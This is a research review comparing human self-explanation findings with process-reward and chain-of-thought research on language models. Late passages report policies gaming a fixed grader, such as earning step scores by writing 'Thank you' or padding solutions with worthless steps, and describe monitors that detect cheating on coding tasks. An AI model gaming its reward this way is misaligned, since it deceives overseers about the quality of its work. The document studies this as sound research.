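Explaining may help learners fill gaps in the material. Researchers who analyzed physics problems like those in the 1989 study found that the textbook stated only 50% to 60% of the rules needed to solve them. Students had to work out the rest, and those who had explained little made more errors because they lacked a rule. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, which reanalyzed the 1989 data, likewise describes students building general knowledge that completed their understanding of the principles.

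One of the eighth graders read that the septum divides the heart lengthwise, and that one side pumps blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body. She concluded that the septum works like a wall and keeps the blood on the two sides from mixing. Chi and colleagues found that 41% of the students' explanations connected a sentence to earlier ones, and that at least 30% drew on common sense or other background knowledge.

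Explaining may also help students correct mistaken beliefs. One boy thought blood went straight from the lungs to the rest of the body. After reading that it returns to the heart first, he explained that the heart has to pump it again. The researchers think frequent, small explanations help because a new sentence can then contradict one specific belief, which is easier to change than a whole theory.

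By contrast, they describe a child who had read about blood clots and correctly explained that platelets form a scab over a cut. When an interviewer asked for the child's own theory, the child said the cut blood vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it. The child had learned the textbook's theory without giving up the old one.

Finally, explaining may direct attention to general structure. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin, 2017) describes an experiment that Rittle-Johnson published in 2006, which used problems such as 5 + 3 + 7 = 5 + __. Many children think the equals sign means "get the total", so they answer 15 or 20 instead of 10. Some children in the experiment had to explain how and why one answer was correct and a common wrong answer was not.

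These children solved more problems, including unfamiliar kinds, right after the lesson and two weeks later. They also invented new methods, even if they had already learned one. But they did no better on a separate test of what the equals sign means. Their explanations mostly described how to get the answer and rarely said why the method worked.

### The average effect

Bisra and colleagues combined the results of 64 research reports in a meta-analysis published in 2018. Bisra (2020), in *Inducing self-explanation*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, reports an average effect of $g = 0.55$ across 69 comparisons. The effect size $g$ is the difference between the groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations:

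$$g \approx \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{prompted}}-\text{mean}_{\text{control}}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

(The full formula also corrects slightly for small samples.) If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.55 means that the average student who received prompts scored higher than about 71% of the students who didn't receive them.

The effect varied considerably between studies. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), lists the averages for each type of study. These are the most informative:

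| | Type of study | Average effect ($g$) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | No additional explanation | 0.67 | 41 |
| | An instructor's explanation | 0.35 | 6 |
| | Another learning strategy | 0.30 | 7 |
| Prompt | Define or elaborate a concept | 0.87 | 13 |
| | Explain part of the material | 0.68 | 12 |
| | Justify one's own choice | 0.42 | 20 |
| | Reflect on one's planning or performance | 0.19 | 3 |
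| Task | Reading a text | 0.79 | 14 |
| | Solving problems | 0.48 | 20 |
| | Studying worked examples | 0.36 | 8 |

The average effect of self-explanation was about half as large when the control group received an explanation or used another strategy. In more than half of the comparisons, the control group had no such help, so the overall average of 0.55 is higher than the gain a teacher could expect from replacing another good activity with self-explanation.

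Prompts about concepts worked better than prompts that asked students to reflect on their own planning or performance. The average effect of the reflection prompts was not distinguishable from zero, and students may have explained their own behavior instead of the material in the test. The differences between tasks look large but could be due to chance.

Six comparisons from East Asia had an average effect of 1.91, which raised the overall figure. The averages for North America and Europe were 0.53 and 0.48. Almost all the East Asian studies used texts and gave their control groups neither an explanation nor another strategy. Studies with either feature tended to find larger effects, so we can't attribute the difference to region alone.

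Bisra also tested how specific a prompt should be, in an online experiment with 126 people who read short passages. One group received prompts about specific content, another received generic prompts that would fit any passage, and a third received none. The generic group did best on short-answer questions, perhaps because generic prompts let readers decide what to explain based on the gaps in their own understanding. In the meta-analysis, generic prompts also had a higher average effect than specific ones (0.68 versus 0.51), but that difference could be due to chance.

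### Newer meta-analyses

A 2023 meta-analysis by Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples in mathematics helped students overall, with a medium effect. The team screened 8,033 abstracts and kept 43 articles, according to the University of Delaware. But the examples helped less when students also had to explain them, as The Learning Scientists' *Worked Examples* reports. Learning and the Brain quotes the team's conclusion that adding self-explanation prompts "may not be a fruitful design modification".

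This result doesn't necessarily contradict the positive average of 0.36 for worked examples in the table, because the two analyses made different comparisons. Bisra and colleagues used experiments in which one group received prompts and another didn't. Barbieri and colleagues asked whether the benefit of worked examples was smaller in studies that included prompts. Those studies may have differed in other ways, such as their topics or the students' prior knowledge. The 0.36 is therefore better evidence about the effect of prompts, though it comes from only eight comparisons. The newer result is still a good reason not to add prompts to every worked example.

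A broader analysis by Thomann and Deutscher (2025) covers hints, questions and feedback in digital learning. TUM's *Effective Scaffolding Through Prompts in Digital Learning* gives an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 68 experiments, before correction for publication bias (the tendency to publish successful experiments more often than unsuccessful ones). The analysis mixes many kinds of prompts, so it shows little about self-explanation in particular.

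### Mathematics, delayed tests and classrooms

Rittle-Johnson and colleagues combined 26 published experiments on mathematics. They separated procedural knowledge (carrying out a method), conceptual knowledge (understanding the principle) and transfer (adapting a method to a new kind of problem). When an experiment had several versions of each condition, they compared the strongest form of self-explanation with the strongest control.

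| Test | Outcome | Average effect | 95% interval | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | Procedural | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.49 | 19 |
| | Conceptual | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.57 | 16 |
| | Transfer | 0.46 | 0.16 to 0.76 | 9 |
| Delayed | Procedural | 0.13 | −0.13 to 0.39 | 7 |
| | Conceptual | −0.05 | −0.29 to 0.19 | 6 |
| | Transfer | 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.63 | 6 |

Explaining to oneself has small to moderate immediate effects. They are largest for transfer, which fits the idea that explaining draws attention to general structure. After a week to a month, only the effect on transfer was distinguishable from zero. Few experiments included a delayed test, so the other effects may be real but too small to detect.

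Repeated testing may work better than self-explanation for long-term memory. Larsen, Butler and Roediger (2013) tested medical students six months after they had studied. Both methods helped, but repeated testing had a much stronger effect. Combining them was slightly better than testing alone, though that difference could be due to chance.

Only seven of the mathematics experiments took place in realistic classroom settings. Their average effect was 0.38 on procedural knowledge and 0.15 on conceptual knowledge, and either could be due to chance. Four of the seven used computer tutoring software, which can respond to each student immediately, and the other three were in college courses. There is therefore very little evidence about ordinary school classrooms, where nobody checks that each student tries to explain.

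Explaining helped more with concepts when students had support in explaining well. In some experiments, students first saw good explanations and practiced explaining. In others, they filled in the blanks of an explanation or chose a principle from a list. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) trained mathematics undergraduates to explain each line of a proof using earlier lines or what they already knew. In two laboratory experiments, trained students understood proofs much better, with effect sizes of 0.98 and 1.17. In a classroom experiment, the effect sizes were smaller, at 0.41 and 0.35.

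Support didn't clearly improve procedural knowledge or transfer. A format can also make explaining too easy to help much. In the meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues, two comparisons in which students picked explanations from a list had an average effect of only 0.24, which could be due to chance.

### Explaining one's own wrong ideas

Students who explain their own ideas may strengthen mistaken ones. Kuhn and Katz (2009) had schoolchildren predict the results of a scientific experiment. Some also had to explain why they thought each variable would or wouldn't affect the outcome. Many of their ideas were wrong, and these children later did worse at drawing conclusions from evidence than children who had only made predictions. Explaining seems to have kept their attention on their own theories and away from evidence against those theories.

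Siegler (1995) tested two kinds of explanation on five-year-olds. After trying a problem, one group explained the correct solution and another explained their own solution before learning whether it was right. A third group solved the problems without explaining. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues report that the children who explained correct solutions solved substantially more problems, while those who explained their own did no better than those who didn't explain.

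Explaining one's own work can still help if the work is usually right. Gagné and Smith (1962) asked high-school boys to give a reason for each move as they solved easy problems, which they mostly got right. These boys later did better on harder problems than boys who hadn't given reasons.

Wrong explanations don't always hurt learning, either. In the 1994 experiment, about a quarter of the students' self-explanations were wrong, but Chi and colleagues found no sign that these did harm. The next few sentences of the passage could contradict a mistake and let the student fix it, but the children in Kuhn and Katz's experiment had to recognize the conflict in the evidence themselves.

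Students can also benefit from explaining a wrong answer if they know it is wrong. Booth and colleagues (2013) found that algebra students who explained incorrect worked examples understood the concepts better than students who explained only correct examples. In two studies, students gained from explaining both correct and incorrect material only if they had enough prior knowledge. In algebra classrooms, however, assignments with both kinds of examples were especially effective for students with little prior knowledge.

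### Patterns with exceptions

Looking for a reason encourages people to look for a rule, which can be a mistake if the rule has exceptions. For example, if most tools in a category are heavy but a few are light, a student who finds a reason why heavy tools belong together may stop noticing the light ones.

Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) ran two experiments with college students, one using categories of objects and the other using descriptions of people who tended to behave in a certain way. In both, a general rule fit most examples but not all. Students who explained why each example belonged to its category had more trouble learning the exceptions than students who thought aloud or prepared to explain later. The students who explained also applied the rule to new examples whose features conflicted with it.

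English grammar is a practical example because its rules have many exceptions. Wylie and colleagues studied adults learning English as a second language. Those who explained correct sentences became better at stating the rule but not at using it, even though they spent much more time on the material.

Explaining can also make people remember fewer details. In an experiment by Legare and Lombrozo (2014), preschool children who explained how a device worked remembered less about features such as the color of its parts, but were better at applying the causal principle to a new task. Whether explaining helps therefore depends on what the children need to learn.

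### Attention to concepts at the expense of procedures

Prompting learners to explain can improve one kind of knowledge while reducing another. Berthold and colleagues (2011) had college students study tax law on a computer. One group answered questions about the principles behind the rules, and the other took notes. The group that answered questions wrote more about the principles and understood them better, but did fewer calculations while studying and was worse at solving problems afterward.

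Two of the same researchers had seen a similar pattern with high-school students learning probability. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues calculate that the prompts raised conceptual knowledge by 0.84 standard deviations and lowered procedural knowledge by 0.21, a loss that a test of concepts alone would not have shown.

Explaining can also reduce learners' conceptual knowledge. Große and Renkl (2006) gave college students several ways to solve the same probability problems and asked how the methods were alike and how they differed. The students who answered these questions scored 0.69 standard deviations lower on conceptual knowledge than students who studied the examples without explaining, and no better on procedural knowledge.

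A self-explanation prompt needs to match what students are supposed to learn. Asking why a step works should help with principles, and asking how to carry it out should help with methods, but few experiments have compared the two. In one that did, high-school physics students learned to apply procedures better when they restated and completed the steps of worked examples than when they described what each step added to their knowledge. The researchers didn't test conceptual knowledge, so they could have missed a gain there.

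### Instruction that already explains the concept

Self-explanation may be redundant if a teacher has already explained the idea. Matthews and Rittle-Johnson (2009) taught elementary-school children that the two sides of an equation represent the same amount. Some then explained correct and incorrect answers while solving problems, and the others solved problems without explaining.

The effects of explaining were close to zero on the same day, ranging from −0.08 to 0.06. On the delayed test they ranged from −0.30 to −0.17, with no sign of a later benefit. DeCaro and Rittle-Johnson (2012) repeated the comparison and again found effects near zero.

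Rittle-Johnson and colleagues suggest that the lesson had already given the children the connections they might have made by explaining. That is plausible, because most children can invent a correct method for these problems once they understand the equals sign. The researchers expect explanations to remain useful for methods that are harder to invent, such as dividing fractions.

Another possible reason is that, in both experiments, the children who didn't explain used the extra time to solve more problems. This practice may have helped them as much as explaining helped the others. To separate the two possibilities, researchers would need to vary the lesson and the amount of practice independently.

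The evidence is also mixed on whether students should explain an idea themselves or receive an explanation. In the meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues, self-explanation had an advantage of 0.35 over an instructor's explanation across six comparisons. An earlier meta-analysis of six studies, by Wittwer and Renkl (2010), found no difference. Self-explanation tended to work better in studies where students could produce reasonable explanations and to show no advantage where they struggled to do so.

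### The same amount of time

Explaining takes time that students could spend on something else. In one probability experiment, students who explained spent about 75 minutes on the task, while the control group spent 45. Some of the benefit of explaining in such experiments could come from studying longer.

McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2013) tested self-explanation with three groups of children learning about the equals sign. All of them first learned a correct method. One group then solved problems and explained answers, a second solved the same problems without explaining, and a third solved additional problems to match the time the first group spent explaining.

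The children who explained gained more conceptual and procedural knowledge than the second group. Most of this advantage disappeared against the third group, which practiced for as long as they did. The children who explained still tended to be better at recognizing the structure of an equation and at solving new kinds of problems, but not on other parts of the test. The four effect sizes that Rittle-Johnson and colleagues list for this experiment range from −0.01 to 0.28.

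Aleven and Koedinger (2002) obtained a more favorable result with high-school students who used geometry software in class. To explain a step, students chose the principle behind it from a list. The effect was 1.31 in the first experiment, where study times weren't comparable, and 0.61 in the second, where they were. Even the smaller effect is substantial, and here too the students who didn't explain their steps solved extra problems instead. The support of the list may be why these students gained more than the children in McEldoon's experiment, who had to find their own words.

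The meta-analyses don't settle how much of the benefit comes from the extra time students spend explaining. Clearing House Unterricht lists an average effect of 0.72 when students who explained took longer and 0.41 when both groups took equally long. The difference could be due to chance, and the second average comes from only five comparisons. For 47 of the 69 comparisons, the original researchers didn't report enough about time to tell whether the groups took equally long.

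Rittle-Johnson and colleagues also found no significant difference between experiments that controlled for time and those that didn't. They take this as evidence that the benefit of explaining doesn't come only from extra study time. But each of their tests covered only 9 to 19 experiments, too few to rule out an important difference. When a paper didn't report study times, they had to infer from its design whether the groups had spent equally long.

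What the control group did with the time explains part of the conflict. In several experiments, students who explained did better than control students who kept studying in their own way. When control students used the time to solve more problems, the advantage of explaining ranged from none to substantial. Practice gives students another chance to notice how problems are related, especially if a teacher has arranged the problems to bring that out. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues conclude that too few experiments have compared explaining with equal time spent on unfamiliar problems.

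## Whether the human findings carry over to models

In the experiments on self-explanation, researchers mostly asked people to explain material and then tested what they had learned, and seldom rewarded them for explaining well. A student explaining a sentence may notice that it contradicts something she believed, but a process reward changes a model only through a score, which doesn't include the reason a step was marked down.

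Two other techniques are closer to self-explanation. Developers can prompt a model to reason before it answers, which leaves its parameters unchanged, or train it to predict explanations from another source. The closest human parallel to process rewards is accountability, in which people know that someone will judge how they made a decision.

### Answering for a decision

People under process accountability have to justify how they reached a decision, while those under outcome accountability are judged only on the result. Many psychologists have favored process accountability because they worry that people judged on results become anxious, cling to failing plans and think less carefully.

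*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when accountability reduces biases in judgment, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Tetlock later said in an interview (Government Executive, 2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. In the form that helps, people know before they decide that they will have to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They also feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

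The task matters too. In three experiments reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga asked people to estimate a quantity from several cues. Process accountability led to better estimates than outcome accountability when each cue simply added to the answer, but not when the cues combined in more complex ways. In two of the experiments, the effect also depended on people's analytical intelligence and thinking style.

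Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found no benefit in either kind of task. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. Everyone made 250 estimates with feedback and earned money for accuracy. One group also had to justify 20 of the estimates. Their chance of winning a €50 voucher was higher the more closely another person could reproduce an estimate from its justification. This group was therefore rewarded for both process and outcome, while the control group was rewarded for outcome alone.

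On new bugs, the average error was 6.2 for people who had justified their estimates and 5.5 for the control group. The data favored no difference between the groups by about 5.6 to 1. A second experiment, with 110 people, used a task where the effects of the cues simply added together, so process accountability should have helped. The errors were 6.2 with justifications and 5.8 without, and the data favored no improvement by 11 to 1. People who gave better reasons weren't noticeably more accurate in either experiment.

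The voucher rewarded explanations that another person could follow, even if the estimate was wrong, so it rewarded readability more than soundness. Yu and colleagues' rewards for informative traces likewise had little effect on models' accuracy.

### A ten-month test with forecasters

Outcome accountability did better in a much longer experiment. In 2014 and 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored a forecasting tournament with 1,850 participants and 137 questions about world events. All the forecasters except a control group took a 90-minute course in methods such as checking how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be scored on accuracy, process, or an equal mixture of the two.

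Half of the process score measured habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from separate forecasters' ratings of the written reasons.

The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and computed their Brier scores, which add up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst. The outcome group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster would get these scores by giving the actual result a probability of about 63%, 61% and 59%, respectively. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the tournament. Differences among individual forecasters were smaller, and those in the mixed group did about as well as those judged on accuracy alone.

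In every group, forecasters who reported using the recommended methods more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was the least accurate. Similarly, a PRM can be good at selecting solutions from a fixed policy but give misleading rewards when a policy trains on its scores. Deliberate gaming is an unlikely explanation for the forecasters' result, because they didn't know exactly which habits counted. The process group also learned its accuracy scores only after the tournament, so it had less feedback on results.

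Rewarding explanations made them more persuasive. Readers changed their forecasts after 10.6% of the comments they saw from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. Each change improved accuracy by about the same amount, whichever group had written the comment.

In an eye-tracking study described in van Rinsum's *How to improve project funding decisions* (2020), a focus on process led to better funding decisions than a focus on outcomes. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that accountability of any kind generally didn't help on politically charged tasks or those with a large element of chance, and sometimes made performance worse. Most experiments favoring process accountability lasted a single session and used stable tasks with known answers. The review chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*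 also identifies gaps in this research.

People who have to justify themselves may say what their audience wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies, in which accountability sometimes led them to stress information their own group would accept rather than the most accurate information.

During training, the same grader scores a policy thousands of times, so the policy can adapt to whatever that grader scores highly. Tetlock's condition that the audience's views be unknown may therefore be hard to meet. Researchers could test this hypothesis by training one policy against a single grader and another against equally accurate graders drawn at random from a pool, then having people check both policies' reasoning.

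### Agents that learned to predict explanations

Explanations can also help a machine learn when its reward doesn't depend on them. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents to find the odd one out among four objects in a simulated room. For example, one object might be the only green one, while the shapes, textures and sizes all came in pairs. The agents earned a reward for choosing the right object. During training, the simulation produced short explanations of which features mattered or why a choice was right or wrong, and some agents had to predict this text.

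Those agents solved the task more than 90% of the time. Agents trained without explanations learned only part of it in a two-dimensional world and stayed near chance in a three-dimensional one. Supplying the explanations as input didn't help, and neither did predicting explanations that had nothing to do with the room. Explanations tied to the agent's own behavior worked best.

In another test, the correct object differed from the others in color, shape and texture during training. The researchers then separated the three features. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by color. Agents whose explanations mentioned only one of the features chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, although the rewards were the same. This resembles the idea that explaining directs a student's attention to general structure.

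But the simulation supplied correct explanations and the agents learned to reproduce them, so the experiment is closer to learning from a teacher than to self-explanation. The agents also started with no knowledge of language, unlike today's models.

Fan and colleagues' later experiment with graders comes closer to self-explanation. Their instruction-following model improved far more when it wrote out its thoughts than when it gave only labels, although nobody scored those thoughts or supplied correct ones. The gain may partly come from the extra computation that writing allows. To separate the effect of explaining from that of extra computation, researchers could compare three models: one that writes explanations, one that writes equally long text unrelated to the reasons, and one that writes explanations and is rewarded for good ones.

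### Tasks where deliberation hurts people

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) took six tasks on which people do worse when they think in words and tested whether models do too. They compared the models' direct answers with their answers after step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Task | Direct answer | Step by step |
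|---|---|---|
| Recognizing strings from an artificial grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Recognizing a face | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learning labels with exceptions | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Noticing a logical contradiction | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging how far cups can tilt | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best apartment (clearest cases) | 80% | 87% |

In the grammar task, the model saw 15 strings that followed hidden rules and judged whether a new string followed them too. On some of these problems, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview got 57.7% right, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. They are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no loss from reasoning on this task.

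The task with exceptions copied a study in which explaining had slowed college students' learning. GPT-4o had to learn labels for ten vehicles, with feedback, over up to 15 rounds. One feature predicted the label for eight of the vehicles, and the license plate identified all ten. When the model answered directly, it usually had all ten right by the second or third round. When it reasoned first, it relied on the general feature and still got only about eight right at the end. Telling it firmly to match license plates removed the problem.

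The other three tasks showed no consistent loss. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have seen far more formal logic than the people in the original experiment, and that they can reread long lists of apartment features. Models also lack the physical intuition that helps people with the cups. The researchers acknowledge that their changes to the tasks could also have removed the effect. The human results therefore help identify tasks where reasoning may hurt a model, but they don't reliably predict whether it will.

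Reasoning still makes some newer models less accurate on some tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), turning on reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B less accurate on tasks about the characters in a text when the prompt contained one example. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with reasoning on or off. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models were more accurate on four of six benchmarks, often because they recovered from errors, but did worse on LogiQA2, which the paper classifies as pattern matching.

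*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) offers a possible parallel to knowledge that people can use but can't put into words. After reasoning step by step, GPT-4o predicted the right number 9.0% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. Predictions taken from its next-token probabilities were right 21.4% of the time. The paper calls this result suggestive because it rests on one prompt and small samples.

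In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed eight models short records of games and asked them to work out the hidden rules. Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one unusual chess rule, models without built-in reasoning were right 55–65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. The paired models also differed in other ways, and two of the four reasoning models had only 32 billion parameters.

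They explain the losses with a simple model of how an error changes from one step to the next:

$$e_k = (1-\gamma\alpha)\,e_{k-1}-\gamma\varepsilon_k$$

Here $e_k$ is the error after step $k$, $\gamma$ is the weight given to the new step, $\alpha$ is how well the step addresses the real question, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise. With $\gamma=0.5$ and no noise, a well-aimed step ($\alpha=0.8$) cuts the error by 40%, while a misdirected one ($\alpha=-0.4$) increases it by 20%. Jin and colleagues improved accuracy without retraining by guiding how the models split up the problem, solved the parts and summarized the answer. The loss therefore seems to have come from the steps the models took, and better steps might avoid it.

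Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used the human parallel to predict that if reasoning disrupts statistical associations in models, it should also weaken stereotyped word associations. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias), reasoning lowered Claude's score from 0.589 to 0.181 and that of OpenAI's models from 0.413 to 0.130. Gemini's and Llama's scores hardly changed. Reasoning also did not weaken non-social associations, such as the negative associations of the word "cause", which often appears beside words like "damage". A general disruption of statistical associations would have weakened both kinds, so the results show a limit to the parallel.

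These experiments are difficult to repeat on current models. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that models often reasoned even when told to give only the answer. The researchers prevented this by writing the start of the answer for the model and cutting off its response after 16 tokens. Reasoning raised the score of the commercial model Qwen4-Max by 2.7 points compared with the direct answers it gave on request, but by 16.0 points compared with the forced ones. If some of the direct answers in the 2024 study contained hidden reasoning, the true losses could be larger than reported. The flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off, so a new version of the study would need forced answers.

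### Five conditions compared

These deliberation experiments all tested what happens when a model reasons before answering. None rewarded the model for reasoning well, so they are only indirect evidence about process rewards. The table compares the human findings with the model evidence on five conditions.

| Condition | People | Models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting ability | Mixed results for strong and weak students | A step reward helped most when success was rare but possible | Unclear |
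| Quality of guidance or grading | Support in explaining improved conceptual learning | Unreliable graders often lowered accuracy | Agrees in direction |
| Exceptions to a rule | Explaining slowed the learning of exceptions | Reasoning slowed it too, but there is no direct test of step rewards | Agrees for prompting, missing for rewards |
| Effort taken from practice | Extra practice removed most of the advantage in one study but not in another | No comparison at equal total cost | Missing |
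| Delayed or new tests | After a delay, only transfer clearly benefited | Some gains extended to new subjects, but there are no delayed tests | Partly agrees, missing for delay |

**Starting ability.** The model result comes from Clay and colleagues' experiment on a single problem. Hoffmann and colleagues report that de Langhe's team found a related pattern in people, where those who scored low on a scale of rational thinking applied rules more consistently when they had to justify their process. Step rewards may help most when a policy succeeds occasionally, but this is a hypothesis. To test it, researchers could take several checkpoints of one model with success rates from 1% to 50% on the same problems, train each with and without step rewards from the same grader, and test them on new problems.

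Researchers testing whether the human findings carry over to models would also need to define ability and gain carefully, because whether stronger models benefit more from reasoning can depend on the choice of baseline. Ariel and colleagues compared models on a 500-problem MATH test. Each extra point of accuracy without reasoning went with about 1.07 more points of gain from reasoning when they forced the models to answer directly, but 0.03 when they just asked them to.

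**Quality of guidance or grading.** People and models both do better with good guidance, but for different reasons. A poor prompt may draw a student's attention to the wrong thing, while a policy with a poor grader may learn to exploit the grader's errors, for example by filling a solution with worthless steps. No study has directly tested the hypothesis that both face a similar quality threshold, below which guidance does more harm than good. Researchers could test models using the proof checker Lean, because its step labels are exact. They could corrupt 10%, 25% or 40% of the labels, either at random or always for the same kind of step, and find where step rewards start to lower the number of finished proofs. A matching study would give students prompts with the same shares of misleading hints.

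**Exceptions to a rule.** Step rewards might make exceptions harder to learn if the grader gives higher scores to general reasons. It could score "most red cars belong to group A" above "this license plate appeared earlier with label B", even though only the second gives the right label for an exception. The vehicle task could test this hypothesis by rewarding one policy for correct labels, another for general reasons and a third for any reason that the earlier examples support. If the hypothesis is right, the policy rewarded for general reasons should do worst on the exceptions.

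**Effort taken from practice.** Rezaei Ravari and colleagues came closest to giving a control policy extra practice. Their outcome-only baseline sampled twice as many solutions per problem in training but still did worse on MATH than the policy with step scores. This suggests that extra attempts can't always replace step feedback, but the comparison doesn't count the resources used to build the grader. Testing whether extra practice could match step rewards would require giving two policies the same total resources. One would use part of them for step labels and grading, and the other would use all of them for more problems and attempts.

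**Delayed or new tests.** FAPO, which penalized right answers with flawed reasoning, improved programming performance even though training used only mathematics. This fits the human finding that explaining helps most with transfer, though one result can't establish a pattern. A delay alone doesn't affect a model, because its parameters stay fixed between tests. The closest equivalent is further training on something else, which can overwrite earlier learning. Researchers could train two policies to the same accuracy in mathematics, one with outcome rewards and one with step rewards, then train both on the same unrelated tasks and retest them. If the human pattern carries over, the policy with step rewards should do better on new kinds of problem but not on the kinds it practiced.

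## When a performance gain amounts to a negative alignment tax

Most experiments with step rewards measure accuracy. A gain in accuracy is a negative alignment tax only if the method also improves some property that matters for safety and is more accurate than the best alternative at the same total cost. To support the claim, researchers also need evidence that both improvements hold in larger models and longer training runs.

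### The full cost of a gain

A developer who adds step rewards also pays for labels, for training a grader and for running it on every solution. The prices and accuracies in this example are hypothetical.

| | Outcome reward | Step reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training the policy | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 50,000 human step labels at $0.60 | | $30,000 |
| Training the grader | | $4,000 |
| Running the grader during training | | $6,000 |
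| Total | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 66% |

The tax is minus six points before accounting for the difference in cost. The developer could have spent the other $40,000 on more problems and samples for outcome training. If outcome training reaches 67% on a budget of $60,000, the tax at that cost is 67 − 66, or plus one point.

Reusing the labels and the grader can make the tax negative again. Their $34,000 cost, spread over four policies, comes to $8,500 each, which brings the total cost per policy to $34,500. If outcome training reaches 64% for the same amount, the tax is minus two points. This assumes the grader stays accurate on all four policies, which is doubtful given how quickly some policies have learned to exploit a fixed grader.

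The cost of running the model matters too. Suppose each policy will answer ten million questions. The baseline costs 0.2 cents per question, or $20,000 in all, and the step-rewarded policy costs $10,000 more because its traces are 50% longer. If spending that $10,000 on more outcome training would raise the baseline to 65%, the step-rewarded policy's advantage would shrink from two points to one.

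The baseline also has to be strong. Sullivan and Koller's repair to GRPO, which needs no step grader, improved one small model by more than VPPO's step labels improved any model they were tested on. The two studies used different models, so their gains aren't directly comparable, but a step reward that beats ordinary GRPO might not beat the repaired version.

### What OpenAI's 2023 result measured

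One objection to OpenAI's claim of a negative alignment tax is that its experiments measured mathematical ability, and the claim extends the results to safety only by analogy. Lightman and colleagues compared how often two graders picked correct answers. None of their tests involved deception, hidden goals or harmful requests, so the results can't show that process supervision makes models safer in these areas.

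OpenAI supported the safety half of its claim by argument. It reasoned that step rewards encourage a model to follow a process people have approved, which makes interpretable reasoning more likely, while an outcome reward may reinforce a bad process that is harder to examine. It also counted logical mistakes as hallucinations and called reducing hallucinations a critical step towards aligned AI.

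The best reply to the objection is that the safety benefit comes from the design of the reward. If training rewards steps that people approve, the model should learn to reason in ways people approve. The experiments tested whether the method reduces performance, since such a loss might have kept developers from adopting it.

This reply would be convincing if rewarding approved steps reliably taught a model to produce them. Lightman and colleagues never trained a policy on their grader, and some later attempts to do this kind of training went badly. Palandye and colleagues' policy, trained only on process rewards, gave more right answers than the starting model but far fewer valid traces. Cheng and colleagues' policies eventually earned high step scores for writing "Thank you". So researchers have to measure the safety benefit in the trained policy, just as they measure accuracy.

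FAPO comes closer to a negative tax because accuracy rose and the share of right answers reached through flawed reasoning fell in the same training runs. But Ding and colleagues didn't give the outcome-trained policy the resources that went into the flaw detector. Sounder reasoning in competition mathematics is also only distantly related to the behavior that worries safety researchers.

### Arguments for negative taxes and evidence of positive ones

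In their 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued more broadly that supervising the process lets people apply machine learning to tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, where results come too late or are too hard to measure. They also thought it safer, because a system that optimizes a measure of results may do harm along the way. On tasks like these, a competing system trained on outcomes may not exist, so process supervision could have a negative alignment tax if it works at all.

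*The case for a negative alignment tax*, published by the company AE Studio in 2024, disputes the assumption that aligning a model must make it less capable. For example, developers adopted training on human feedback partly for safety, and it also made language models much more useful. The argument works when users want the same thing as safety researchers, such as a model that follows instructions, but it is weaker for properties that users don't notice, such as whether a reasoning trace reveals what the model is about to do.

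Some recent evidence on reasoning models points to a positive tax. Huang and colleagues reported in *Safety Tax* (2025) that when models had already learned to reason, safety training made them less harmful but worse at reasoning.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes another positive tax, on monitorability. The company built 13 evaluations to measure how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict something about a model's behavior. In some, the researchers change the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell from the trace why the answer changed. In others, the monitor must identify which of a few methods the model used, or predict whether the output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task.

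The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no negative cases.

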